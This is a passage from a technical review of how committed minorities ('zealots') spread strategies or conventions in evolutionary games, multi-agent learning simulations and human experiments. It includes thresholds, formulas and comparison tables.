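At 0.2 zealots per ordinary agent, exactly on the border between fast and slow takeover, the theory predicts N^(3/2) steps, or √N rounds. Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 0.3 makes takeover twenty times faster in a population of 100. In a population of 1,000, takeover happens in practice at 0.3 but not at 0.1.

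In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring (2006) studied how long a single newcomer's strategy needs to take over a population without zealots, counting only the runs in which it succeeds. They found that this takes N ln N steps in games like the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game, and exponential time only in games like snowdrift, where the two strategies coexist. A lone cooperator among defectors therefore takes over quickly if it takes over at all, but its chance of doing so is exponentially small. Cooperating zealots keep reintroducing cooperation until it takes over, and the wait is exponentially long because each introduction is so unlikely to succeed.

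*Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) reports a similar divide, again without zealots. Two strategies on opposite sides of the game's equilibrium coexist for a time that grows exponentially with population size. If both are on the same side, one dies out in a time that grows only linearly. With three strategies, one of the two on the same side disappears first, and the remaining two then coexist.

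### How many zealots each game needs

When w is below 1, fitness takes the place of payoff in f, which then splits into two parts:

$$f_w(y) = (1-w)\,m(1+m) + w\,f(y)$$

The first part is the zealots' pull in the voter model, which is positive at every y as long as there are zealots and w is below 1. The second part can be negative but is bounded below, so the total is always positive when w is small enough. This explains Nakajima and Masuda's finding that weak selection makes takeover fast whatever the payoffs, even for a strategy that loses every encounter.

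Without zealots, m is zero and the first part vanishes, so a smaller w shrinks the drift but never reverses it. A game that is exponentially slow at w = 1 is still exponentially slow at w = 0.01, but with a smaller exponent.

Setting the minimum of f_w to zero gives the zealot ratio above which takeover is fast. This threshold is w(T−1) for the prisoner's dilemma and w/2 for the snowdrift game used so far (β = 1.5 in Nakajima and Masuda's notation). For the coordination game, it is the value of m that satisfies m(1+m) = w/(8−4w). At w = 1, that value is (√2−1)/2, or about 0.207.

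| Game | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 1.2 | 0.2 (16.7%) | 0.1 (9.1%) | 0.02 (2.0%) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 2 | 1 (50%) | 0.5 (33.3%) | 0.1 (9.1%) |
| Snowdrift | 0.5 (33.3%) | 0.25 (20%) | 0.05 (4.8%) |
| Coordination | 0.207 (17.2%) | 0.077 (7.2%) | 0.013 (1.3%) |

Each cell gives the ratio first and the share in brackets. The values vary as much within a single row as between games. A critical share for agents that copy success is therefore nearly meaningless unless the selection strength is also stated.

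Above these thresholds, "fast" means that the takeover time grows with ln N, but it can still be long. Zealots convert the ordinary agents at roughly the voter model's pace or slower. At that pace, a zealot share of 1% takes about 520 rounds to convert 10,000 ordinary agents.

The prisoner's dilemma condition first appeared in an infinite-population model. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012) showed that everyone ends up cooperating if T is at most 1 + m/w, and gave a formula for the plateau that cooperation reaches otherwise. With T = 2 and one zealot per ten ordinary agents, the plateau is 10% of the ordinary agents when w = 1, 35% when w = 0.5, and 67% when w = 0.2. At w = 0.1 it reaches 100%. A plateau lasts forever in an infinite population, so the model doesn't give the time a finite population would stay there. The finite model gives that time and has the same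 threshold.

Masuda notes that when T = 2, w must be above 1/3 for the most successful agent to be more than twice as likely to be copied as the least successful. He thought fairly weak selection was realistic for people, citing an experiment in which subjects failed to imitate the best performer about 30% of the time.

In the Moran process, success can't count for more than it does at w = 1, but the Fermi rule has no such limit. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) applies the Fermi rule to a coordination game where cooperation gives the better outcome but is risky. The critical ratio of fixed-policy to imitating agents was about 0.08 (7% of all agents) at a selection strength of 1 and about 0.4 (29%) at 10, and the study found no critical mass at 100. Thresholds can therefore be higher than the table's w = 1 values when agents respond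 strongly to differences in score.

### The same company in three games

The company's 20 zealots and 100 ordinary agents can play all three games at w = 1. The first row is the voter model, where payoffs have no effect.

| Game | Rounds until half of 100 first convert | Until all 100 convert | Until all of 1,000 convert, same share | Until all of 10,000 convert, same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
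| Payoffs ignored | 4 | 21 | 34 | 48 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 1.2 | 7 | 53 | about 160 | about 490 |
| Coordination | 56 | 61 | roughly 750 | roughly 30 trillion |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 328 | about 10^16 | about 10^157 |

In a population of 100, cooperation spreads to half the agents fastest in the snowdrift game but takes longest to reach all of them. Cooperation earns a high payoff while it is rare, so 70 agents convert within about 9 rounds. The plateau, at y = m + 0.5, is also at 70. Going from 90 converts to 100 takes 269 of the 328 rounds.

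The coordination game has the opposite pattern. Its plateau is at 10 converts and its tipping point is at 20. Going from 10 to 40 converts takes 49 of the 61 rounds, and the remaining 60 agents convert in about 6 rounds.

This plateau and tipping point, and the critical share of 17.2%, are the same as for agents that copy only when two others agree. In the coordination game, an agent's payoff and the number of slots its side has on the wheel are both proportional to the number of agents on that side, so the side's total weight on the wheel grows with the square of its size. Requiring two agents to agree also makes a side's influence grow with the square of its size. Only the speed differs, because many updates under the two-agent rule leave the agent unchanged.

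An observer who adds zealots one at a time would see a sudden change in the coordination game but not in the other two. Kitching and colleagues studied a family of games in which an agent earns α when it matches its partner and 1 − α when it doesn't. For α above ½, matching pays, and the critical zealot share is

$$p_c = \frac{2\alpha+1-2\sqrt{2\alpha}}{2\alpha-1}$$

This equals 17.2% at α = 1 and falls to about 10% at α = 0.75. For α below ½, agents do better by differing, and the critical share is (1−2α)/(1−α), which is two-thirds at α = 0.25. With 100 agents, the takeover time dropped abruptly at the critical share in games that reward matching but declined smoothly in games that reward differing. This is because the plateau in games that reward differing rises all the way to full conversion before it disappears, so crossing the critical share changes little. In games that reward matching,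 the plateau is still low when it meets the tipping point and vanishes.

Whether a plateau counts as failure depends on what the zealots are for. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.2, a ratio of 0.19 is below the threshold, so full takeover would effectively never happen in a large population, yet 95% of the ordinary agents cooperate at the plateau. Even at a ratio of 0.1, a population of 100 first reaches half cooperation in about 20 rounds, though takeover needs 578. The mean takeover time is the right measure if one remaining defector can spoil the outcome, but it is far too pessimistic if the zealots only need to keep a shared test environment mostly tidy.

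Takeover times also vary widely around the mean. Once a population has settled on a plateau, its chance of escaping is about the same in every round, so the waiting times are roughly exponentially distributed. About one run in ten ends within a tenth of the mean, and a few last several times as long as the mean. This variation matters little when the mean is trillions of rounds, but a lot when it is a few hundred.

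### When the zealots' strategy pays better

So far the zealots' strategy has earned less than the alternative, at least while it was rare. Suppose instead that A earns at least as much as B in every mix of the two. Then F_A is never below F_B, and (i+M)F_A exceeds iF_B for any positive number of zealots. The drift favours A at every number of converts, so there is no critical mass.

With T = 1.2 and w = 1, a single zealot that always defects takes over 100 cooperators in about 30 rounds, compared with 165 when payoffs don't count. Twenty cooperating zealots take longer, needing 53 rounds to convert 100 defectors, and one cooperating zealot alone never makes any progress at w = 1.

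A non-zealot newcomer isn't guaranteed to take over, even when its strategy is better. Antal and Scheuring show that in a large population it takes over with probability 1 − d/b, where d is what the established strategy earns against itself and b is what the newcomer's strategy earns against the established one. For the lone defector, that probability is 1 − 1/1.2, or 17%. In five cases out of six, the established strategy happens to replace it while it is still rare, which can't happen to a zealot.

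When selection is strong, agents therefore resist a low-scoring strategy and quickly adopt a high-scoring one, even if it gains at the group's expense. Weak selection leaves them open to both. Making agents better at spotting what works for their peers protects a population against zealots for wasteful habits, but not against a zealot whose exploitative habit scores well.

Nakajima and Masuda also treat the case where A has fitness r and B has fitness 1, regardless of the mix. At w = 1, takeover is fast if r is above 1/(1+m), which equals 1 − p. Zealots can therefore quickly spread a worse method if its fitness disadvantage is smaller than their share of the population. For example, with a share of 16.7%, they can quickly spread a method that does 16% worse than the one it replaces.

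A strategy can need a critical mass even if everyone would be better off if all agents used it. Suppose the new file format earns 2 per match instead of 1, and mismatches still earn nothing. Substituting these payoffs into f gives a critical ratio of 0.112 at w = 1, or 10.1% of all agents. Doubling the benefit lowers the requirement from 17.2% but doesn't remove it. The need for a critical mass depends on how well the zealots' strategy does while it is rare, and the first converts still meet mostly users of the old format and earn little.

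### Being copied and paying others

A zealot affects a population by being copied and by giving payoffs to the agents that play against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating zealot gives 1.2 to each defector and only 1 to each cooperator, so these payoffs work against cooperation and all of the zealot's success comes from being copied.

In *Stochastic dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation facilitators*, Mobilia (2012) studied facilitators, agents that have only the second effect, and only on cooperators. A facilitator raises the payoff of cooperators, gives nothing to defectors, and is never copied. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. Selection favours cooperation when facilitators' share of the population exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio.

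Takeover is then likely but not certain. If the last ordinary cooperator switches, nobody is left to copy cooperation from, however many facilitators remain. Under the Fermi rule, with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.1, 500 agents and a facilitator share of 12%, a single cooperator took over 1.8% of the time, about eight times its chance in a population where payoffs don't count. With 200 agents and a share of 8%, which is below the threshold, it took over 0.03% of the time.

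Nakajima and Masuda find the same threshold for the same game. If the zealot share exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio, takeover is fast at every selection strength their model allows. They note that their condition for a cooperating population to resist defectors is the one that would hold if zealots gave benefits only to cooperators. Below that share, weakening selection lets fewer zealots achieve fast takeover, but it doesn't change the threshold for facilitators, because they can work only through payoffs.

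In snowdrift, the payoff effect can be strong enough that adding cooperating zealots reduces cooperation among the ordinary agents. Cardillo and Masuda found this under the Fermi rule with strong selection. Under strong selection, the population settles close to the mix at which both strategies earn the same. Zealots count towards that mix, so each additional one leaves room for one fewer ordinary cooperator. When selection was weak, the ordinary agents cooperated more as zealots were added, as in the Moran process. Whether zealots for a helpful task make other agents more or less likely to do it therefore depends on the copying rule as well as the game.

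### Relaxing the assumptions

The model leaves out spontaneous switching between strategies, or mutation. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model*, prove that when payoffs don't affect copying, random mutation has exactly the same effect as adding zealots for every strategy that mutation can produce. With two strategies and 100 agents, a mutation rate of 0.5% is equivalent to one zealot for each strategy, which is enough to make every split between the two equally likely.

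Even when the zealot ratio is high enough for a fast takeover, payoffs can amplify rare spontaneous switching and keep many ordinary agents away from the zealots' strategy. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma switches to defection on its own in 1% of its updates, with T = 1.2 and a zealot ratio of 0.3, which is well within the fast regime. Each defector then converts 0.92 others on average before it next updates. Those converts convert others in turn, so a single lapse leads to about 13 defections in total if the rest of the population cooperates. In the steady state, where the lapses balance the drift toward cooperation, about 10% of the ordinary agents defect at any time. In the voter model, the same lapses would keep only about 4% away from the zealots' strategy.

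Occasional lapses by zealots seem to matter much less than the number of zealots. Masuda let each zealot return to cooperation with some probability whenever it updated, and otherwise copy like anyone else. When that probability was 0.9, cooperation was almost as common as with perfect zealots, at zealot ratios of 0.05 and 0.1 and under both weak and strong selection. This result is for infinite populations, and Nakajima and Masuda left the effect on finite takeover times for later work. An agent that follows its fixed instructions nine times out of ten could still act as a zealot for most purposes, provided that its lapses are brief and don't spread to the other zealots at the same time.

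The model also assumes that before anyone copies, every agent has a precise score, averaged over games against the whole population. A real agent's score would usually come from a handful of encounters and depend partly on luck. An agent with a bad strategy would then sometimes look successful, which would make copying less sensitive to real differences in success, much as a lower w does. By the argument above, this should help zealots whose strategy scores poorly and slow down those whose strategy scores well. The effective selection strength in a real system may therefore be well below the value of w in the copying rule.

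Finally, every agent in the model can meet every other agent. In a sparse network, a few zealots can make up most of some agents' neighbours and none of others', so the zealot ratio for the whole population no longer describes what each agent encounters.

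## Simulations on networks, in group games and with learning agents

Exact solutions are rarely available when agents meet only their neighbours, play in groups or learn from their own experience, so researchers run simulations. In most of the results, coordination games still differ from other games. The thresholds also depend strongly on the copying rule the modeller chose.

### Three games under two copying rules

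In the games that Cardillo and Masuda simulated, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns T and the cooperator S. Varying T and S gives the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift and the stag hunt, which is named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In the stag hunt, a player earns more by making the same choice as the other player.

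The well-mixed population had 10,000 agents, which followed the Fermi rule at w = 10. In the stag hunt, nearly all the ordinary agents defected until zealots made up about 15% of the population. Above that share, all the ordinary agents cooperated. In the other two games, zealots changed little.

The 15% is about half the 29% from the study's infinite-population equations. The payoffs may have differed, and the equations use exact average payoffs, whereas a simulated agent played only about ten games per round. The resulting noise in scores should help a strategy that does badly while it is rare. With T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, payoffs that match the tipping point Cardillo and Masuda report, the equations also have a critical zealot share of about 45% at w = 100, where Cardillo and Masuda reported no critical mass.

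They also found no critical mass in the prisoner's dilemma or snowdrift under the Fermi rule. Full cooperation does become stable in those games if there are enough zealots, but "enough" can be absurdly many. A lone defector among cooperators earns T − 1 more than they do, and under the Fermi rule its strategy dies out only if the zealot ratio exceeds

$$e^{\,w(T-1)} - 1$$

Under the Moran process the corresponding ratio is just w(T − 1). With T = 1.5, the requirement is the same for a prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.5 and a snowdrift game with S = 0.5:

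| Copying rule | Zealots per ordinary agent | Zealot share |
|---|---|---|
| Moran process, w = 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| Moran process, w = 0.49 | 0.245 | 19.7% |
| Fermi rule, w = 1 | 0.65 | 39% |
| Fermi rule, w = 10 | 147 | 99.3% |

The gap is so wide because only the Moran process caps how much success can count. (Cardillo and Masuda's own figures for Moran-type copying don't agree with each other. Their text gives a ratio of 0.3 for every game, and their table gives 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.06 for the stag hunt and none for snowdrift. The values above come from solving their equations, which also confirm the 0.06, or 5% of all agents.)

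The researchers stopped a run once cooperation had settled below 5%, assuming it would end at zero. With zealots present, cooperation had only reached a plateau, so the simulations can't show an eventual takeover.

### Networks with hubs

Cardillo and Masuda then placed 1,000 agents on three types of network, each with an average of six neighbours per agent. In the first, every agent had exactly six neighbours, and in the second, the connections were random. In the third, a scale-free network, a few hubs had very many neighbours and most agents had few. They chose the zealots' positions at random.

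In the stag hunt, the jump to full cooperation came at a slightly lower zealot share than in the well-mixed population. The prisoner's dilemma changed more. It had a clear critical mass, at a zealot share of about 25%, only on the scale-free network. In snowdrift, cooperation was almost full on the scale-free network without any zealots, and adding zealots reduced it.

Hubs help cooperation because a cooperating hub's payoff rises when its neighbours copy it, while a defecting hub's payoff falls because it has nobody left to exploit. This requires agents to compare total payoffs, summed over all their neighbours. When Cardillo and Masuda used the average payoff per neighbour instead, the results changed for the scale-free network but stayed much the same for the other two. The choice of measure would matter for AI agents too, because a skill library that ranks entries by total downloads favours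 whatever its best-connected contributors use, while one that ranks them by success per use doesn't.

### Games that need a group

Many tasks need more than two participants. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, studied stag hunts with larger groups in well-mixed populations. A minority of cooperating zealots made it easier for cooperation to start but lowered the level at which it settled.

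A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose that groups of five form at random and a project succeeds if at least three members contribute. Success is worth 3.8 to every member, and contributing costs 1. One more contribution makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four members contribute. If a share x of the population contributes, it therefore pays to join them when

$$3.8 \times 6x^2(1-x)^2 > 1$$

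which holds for x between about 30% and 70%. Below 30%, most projects fail anyway, and above 70%, most succeed anyway. Without zealots, then, cooperation has to pass 30% to take off, and it stops at 70%.

Zealots count towards both figures. If they make up 20% of the population, only another 10% has to join before cooperation starts to spread, which is 12.5% of the ordinary agents instead of 30%. But zealots also replace ordinary cooperators, as in snowdrift under strong selection. The total still stops at 70% of the population, so only 62.5% of the ordinary agents contribute, down from 70%.

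This example assumes agents respond only to payoffs. If they also copy zealots simply because there are many of them, as in the Moran process, the resting point moves up, and full cooperation becomes stable once the effect of the zealots' numbers outweighs a lone defector's advantage. That could explain why Dong and colleagues found two new stable outcomes in infinite populations, full cooperation and a mixture. In finite populations, the double effect mostly persisted as the population became very large. In other cases, zealots either had little effect or only helped.

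Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated a group hunt with agents that plan instead of copying. Twenty hunters moved around a 20 × 20 grid with 3 stags and 20 hares. A hunter could catch a hare alone for a reward of 1. Catching a stag took several hunters in the same place and earned each of the required number a reward of 5. The planners inferred what the others were hunting from their movements, simulated 15 possible continuations and chose the target with the best average reward. The zealots always went for a stag.

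The effect of the zealots depended on how many hunters a stag required:

| Hunters needed per stag | Effect of adding zealots on the group's payoff |
|---|---|
| 2 | Falls, because planners manage well without them |
| 3 or 4 | Rises with a few zealots, falls with too many |
| 5 or 6 | Rises steadily |
| 7 or more | No improvement until the zealots reach a critical mass |

A fixed number of zealots can therefore be harmful, useful or useless in the same environment, depending on the difficulty of the task.

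The study's equations also confirm that zealots who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma can spread cooperation only if other agents imitate. Agents that respond only to their own payoffs all defect, however many zealots cooperate around them.

### Cooperating and defecting zealots

Cooperation between ordinary agents often survives because some mechanism protects it from defectors. Shela and Arefin (2026), in *Social viscosity with zealots*, added zealots to models of five such mechanisms. Two are direct reciprocity, in which agents help those who helped them before, and indirect reciprocity, in which they help those with a good reputation. The other three are kin selection, competition between groups, and networks in which cooperators can cluster.

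Cooperating zealots either moved the population towards full cooperation or destabilised it. Defecting zealots stabilised a mixture of cooperators and defectors under both kinds of reciprocity, and led to either coexistence or full defection under the other three mechanisms.

The kind of game each mechanism creates can explain this. Reciprocity earns a high payoff when many others reciprocate and a low one when few do, so it turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If most agents already reciprocate, a few defecting zealots convert some of them but can't push the population past the tipping point, so cooperation falls to a plateau but remains common. In the standard models of the other three mechanisms, whether cooperation earns more than defection doesn't depend on how common cooperation is. If it does earn more, defecting zealots can keep only part of the population defecting.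 If it doesn't, they speed up a collapse of cooperation that would have happened anyway.

AIP's *Cooperation in the presence of zealots and assortative interaction* (2023) summarises a related simulation by Soumen Majhi in which agents were more likely to meet others with the same strategy. Defecting zealots hindered cooperation, but meetings between agents with the same strategy increased it with or without the zealots. Such meetings let cooperators keep more of the benefits they create, so other agents are more likely to copy them.

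### A handful of fixed agents among learners

Computer scientists wanted groups of software agents to settle on shared conventions without a central authority. They noticed that a few agents with fixed strategies could influence which convention emerged.

Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, set up the model that much of this work builds on. Agents meet in random pairs and play a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. They learn by reinforcement, repeating actions that have been rewarded, and do not copy each other or see each other's scores. Zealots can therefore influence learners only by changing which actions are rewarded. They do this in a coordination game because a learner that meets a zealot is rewarded for making the same choice.

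The best-known result from this work is that 4 fixed agents could bring a population of 3,000 to their side, a zealot share of 0.13%. Franks, Griffiths and Jhumka (2012), in *Manipulating convention emergence using influencer agents*, attribute this result to Sen and Airiau and note that the agents had only two options and that no network restricted whom they met. The population also had not yet settled on a convention.

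Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, put 225 learners on a grid and measured how fast a convention formed. One zealot made no difference. Two or three zealots for the same side sped this up, and four sped it up more. With one zealot on each side, the population still settled on a single convention in both of the runs they show, and even the losing zealot's neighbours did not side with it.

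Franks and colleagues set a harder task, in which each of 1,000 agents had a vocabulary linking ten words to ten concepts. This allows ten billion possible conventions, and all the agents started with random ones. From time to time an agent sent part of its vocabulary to its neighbours, and each recipient adopted the best of the pieces it had received. The zealots, called influencer agents in the study, all had the same perfect vocabulary and never changed it. A run lasted 100,000 timesteps, but each agent updated only once every 1,000 timesteps, so a run amounted to about 100 rounds of updates.

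On a scale-free network, 5 zealots in random positions (0.5% of all agents) got their exact vocabulary adopted as the most common one in 43% of runs, and 100 (10%) did so in every run. Position made a large difference. The next table counts a run as a success if the winning vocabulary differed from the zealots' in at most two of its ten links:

| Zealots and their position | Successful runs |
|---|---|
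| 5, fewest neighbours | 20% |
| 5, random | 46% |
| 5, most neighbours | 66% |
| 10, most neighbours | 100% |

*The Effects of Fixed-Strategy Agents on Local Convention Emergence in Multi-agent Systems* also finds that a few fixed-policy agents can steer separate communities within a network.

These takeovers were only partial. Even with 100 zealots, only about 740 of the 1,000 agents used the most common vocabulary at the end. The zealots also had the best possible vocabulary in a population that selected for quality, so stubbornness was not their only advantage. To separate the two effects, Franks and colleagues gave some ordinary agents the same vocabulary but let them change it. With 100 of these agents, the most common vocabulary had 726 users, compared with 743 for 100 zealots. A good starting vocabulary therefore produced almost as much agreement, but only the zealots could determine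 which vocabulary the population agreed on.

When the zealots all shared one random, usually poor vocabulary, fewer agents joined the winning convention, and they joined more slowly. Giving each zealot a different poor vocabulary did less damage.

### Why undecided populations are easy to sway

An evenly divided population in a coordination game will soon move to one side or the other, and anything that breaks the tie can decide which. Without zealots, chance breaks it, so zealots only have to outweigh chance rather than the majority they would face in a settled population.

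The coordination game from the exact theory shows how large the difference is. Suppose that N ordinary agents start evenly split and copy each other by the Moran process at w = 1. Random copying moves the split by about √N/2 agents before payoffs take over. Adding M zealots for A lowers the tipping point by about M agents, so that the population starts above it by that margin. The chance that A wins the initial contest is then approximately

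$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2M}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With M = √N this is about 98%. Overturning a settled convention quickly, on the other hand, takes a fixed share of the population:

| Ordinary agents | Zealots for a 98% chance from an even split | Zealots to overturn a settled convention quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (9.1%) | 21 (17.2%) |
| 1,000 | 32 (3.1%) | 207 (17.2%) |
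| 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 2,071 (17.2%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | about 207,000 (17.2%) |

Changing an established practice takes twice as many zealots as swaying an undecided population when there are 100 agents, and 200 times as many when there are a million. A result showing that a tiny minority can sway a large undecided population is therefore almost no help in estimating how many zealots could change an established practice.

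By this formula, 4 zealots among 3,000 agents would win only about 56% of the time. Learning agents can be more sensitive to zealots than the formula predicts if they try both options for a long time before committing to one, because random variation averages out while the zealots' influence always favors the same option. In Mukherjee and colleagues' related model, agents were still exploring after 145 iterations.

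Zealots had an even easier start in the vocabulary experiments. With ten billion possible conventions, no two ordinary agents began with the same one, so five zealots who shared a vocabulary were already the largest group.

### Overturning a settled convention

*Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions* (Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) tested the harder task of destabilising an established convention. Its 1,000 agents chose among ten actions using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. After 5,000 timesteps, when a convention had settled, the experimenters replaced its best-connected followers with zealots for the second most popular action.

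On a scale-free network, 20 zealots reduced the number of agents following the old convention, and 40 overturned it. On a random network, 50 were too few to overturn it, and the number needed was between 80 and 100. On a small-world network, where most connections are local and a few are long, 40 could slowly replace the convention, but a complete switch required 70 or more.

Those thresholds of 4% to 10% are below the 17.2% for the well-mixed game, but they are shares of agents, and these zealots had far more neighbours than most agents. By the standard formula for scale-free networks of this kind, the best-connected 4% of agents have about 20% of all the connections. In the random network, the best-connected 8 to 10% have about 15 to 18%. An ordinary agent on either network therefore met a zealot in roughly one encounter out of five or six, which is close to the well-mixed threshold. The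 match may be partly coincidence, since Q-learners don't copy other agents. It also fails on the small-world network, where the best-connected 4% have only about 6% of the connections but zealots can win over one cluster at a time.

Marchant and colleagues also tested lock-in, which few simulations do, by turning the zealots back into ordinary learners. On the scale-free network, when 40 zealots stayed for 500 timesteps, the old convention recovered rapidly, although a small group kept the new one. When they stayed for 1,000, the new convention kept its majority. On the small-world network, this took 1,500 timesteps. (Each agent updates about twice per timestep, so these are roughly 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 rounds.) As the theory predicts for a coordination game, the new convention survived even though every learner picked a random action a quarter of the time.

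Using more zealots for a shorter time reduced the total zealot time required, with diminishing returns. Breaking a convention without promoting a particular replacement took more zealots. When 100 zealots were spread over several unpopular actions on the scale-free network, the old convention collapsed after about 1,000 timesteps. A new one, which could not be predicted, had emerged about 2,500 timesteps later. It grew rapidly once the zealots left, because they had been obstructing it too.

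In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) let a zealot swap places with an ordinary neighbour at each timestep (here, one round). Ordinary agents all start on the old convention and adopt whatever most of their neighbours use, keeping their current choice in a tie. The threshold is the zealot share at which half of all agents, including the zealots, use the new convention by the end of the run.

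When the zealots stood still, the threshold was about 25%. Even slight movement lowered it by roughly a factor of ten. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, an agent converts only if at least three of them are on the new side, so well-spaced zealots that never move may never convert anyone. Zealots that wander will sometimes surround an agent by chance. They can also leave behind groups of converts that last, because each member of a two-by-two block of converts has two neighbours on each side, and agents don't switch when there is a tie.

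Longer runs also lowered the threshold, and Shymanski and colleagues concluded that in many configurations takeover would eventually happen. They therefore fitted a formula for the time to full adoption to more than 350,000 runs with 225 agents. According to the formula, doubling the zealot share cuts the time by nearly two-thirds. Giving agents a memory of their neighbours' past choices slows the takeover, but each additional step of memory has less effect than the one before.

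### The copying rule is an assumption

Each of these studies assumed a rule for how agents choose whom to copy and worked out the consequences. None measured how real agents choose. The rule often mattered more than the number of zealots. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, full cooperation needs a zealot share of 5% under one rule in the table above and 99% under another. Agents that respond only to their own payoffs never cooperate.

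Shymanski and colleagues expect that if agents switched with a probability proportional to the share of their neighbours on the new side, the thresholds might shift but the general pattern would hold. More zealots would probably still speed up the takeover. But that switching rule is the voter model, which has no threshold.

Simulations can rule out some claims, such as that a critical mass is a fixed property of a game. They can also identify what to measure in a real population: whether agents copy at all, how steeply they respond to success or to majorities, and which other agents they see. Simulations can't supply those measurements, and Cardillo and Masuda suggest testing their results in experiments with people.

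## Experiments with people

Experiments with people can measure how real imitators respond to zealots, which simulations cannot do. The claim that a committed minority needs to make up about 25% of a population also comes from these experiments. Researchers now apply this figure to artificial agents. Shymanski and colleagues, for example, give 20–30% as the typical estimate before discussing their own simulated agents.

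### Where the 25% comes from

Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30 (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, the software paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't (Centola and colleagues, *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). Players then saw the name their partner had typed, but not who the partner was. Nobody was paid for group-wide agreement, yet every group soon settled on one name.

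Once at most two people deviated from that name, the planted zealots all began typing a new one, such as "Mary", and kept to it until the end. The researchers ran the groups in five pairs, each with one group below 25% zealots and one at or above it:

| | Below 25% | 25% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Zealot share | above 15%, up to 21% | 25% to 31% |
| Groups in which most ordinary players adopted the new name | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
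| Ordinary players using the new name at the end | 6% on average | 72% to 100% |

The trials lasted about 45 rounds on average, and each player interacted once per round. In one pair of groups, a single extra zealot made the difference between failure and success. One person is about 4% of a group of 24, and the gap between the largest minority that failed and the smallest that succeeded was also about 4 percentage points.

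Ten groups are too few to locate a threshold precisely. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and in Centola and colleagues' simulations of small groups over short periods, the threshold isn't sharp and lies somewhere between 20% and 30%. The five failures show only that those minorities didn't take over quickly, since even a small minority eventually wins in the model that accompanies the experiment. The experiment didn't test lock-in, because the zealots stayed until the end of every trial.

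### Memory creates the threshold

In that model, each agent uses the name it has heard most often in its last M interactions. With M = 12, this rule correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. In simulations of large populations, it gave a critical zealot share of 24.2%.

A short calculation reproduces that number. Let x be the share of all agents using the new name, and let g(x) be the chance that most of the last M names an agent heard were the new one, with ties counting half. At a zealot share of p, the population is in balance when

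$$x = p + (1-p)\,g(x)$$

When p is small, this equation has a solution at low x, which is the plateau. For M = 12, the plateau disappears once p passes 24.2%, when just under a third of all agents use the new name. Other memory lengths give very different thresholds:

| Interactions remembered | Critical zealot share |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 4 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 16.5% |
| 12 | 24.2% |
| 100 | about 39% |

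An agent that remembers only one interaction copies the last name it heard. This is the voter model, in which any number of zealots is enough to take over the population. A longer memory makes the old name harder to displace because a short run of encounters with zealots no longer outweighs everything else the agent remembers. The naming game's 10% threshold is close to the threshold for agents that remember four interactions.

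The critical share depends as much on payoffs as on memory. When Centola and colleagues simulated a new name with twice the payoff of the old one, the critical share fell below 10%. They say they don't expect 25% to be a universal value.

### Groups that see everyone's choices

*Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (Ye, Zino and colleagues, 2021) reports less clear-cut results. Each group of 12 included two, three or four bots, so zealots made up 17%, 25% or 33% of the group. Players chose between two products for up to 24 rounds, and after each round they saw what proportion of the group had chosen each. The bots first helped one product become the norm and then all backed the other. The whole group switched in 16 of 20 trials, although the methods section counts six failures, not four. In three of the trials with 25% zealots, one group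 switched quickly, one switched after a long delay and one never switched.

The payments helped the bots, because players received a shared bonus only if the group became unanimous, and the bonus shrank every round. Since the bots never switched, joining them was the only way to collect the bonus, though the players didn't know this. It also helped the bots that the existing norm was weakly established. In 18 of the groups, it had taken only one to three rounds to form.

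These players responded to more than the current majority. In a regression on their choices, having picked an option in the previous round raised the chance of picking it again by 36 percentage points. If everyone else had just switched to an option, the chance of choosing it rose by 31 points. None of the five standard copying rules includes either effect. A model with both effects, fitted to the data, predicts that the new option takes off within 150 rounds when zealots make up more than 25% of the population, and not within 50,000 rounds when they make up less than 19%. In between, the wait depends on how many people are willing to try an unpopular option. As in the exact theory, takeover is certain in the end, so Ye and colleagues focus on how long it takes.

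### Predicting the tipping point from payoffs

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested whether payoffs can predict when a norm will change. Its 1,020 participants formed 54 societies, most with 20 members. Everyone initially earned more by choosing blue, but over time each person's preference switched at random to green, until green was better for all. Two matched players who chose different colours paid a penalty, which rose with the number of people choosing the other colour.

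Suppose that choosing green is worth b more to a player and that the maximum penalty is p (here a payment, not the zealot share). If a fraction f of the others choose green, the expected penalty for green exceeds the one for blue by p(1 − 2f). Switching therefore pays once f is above

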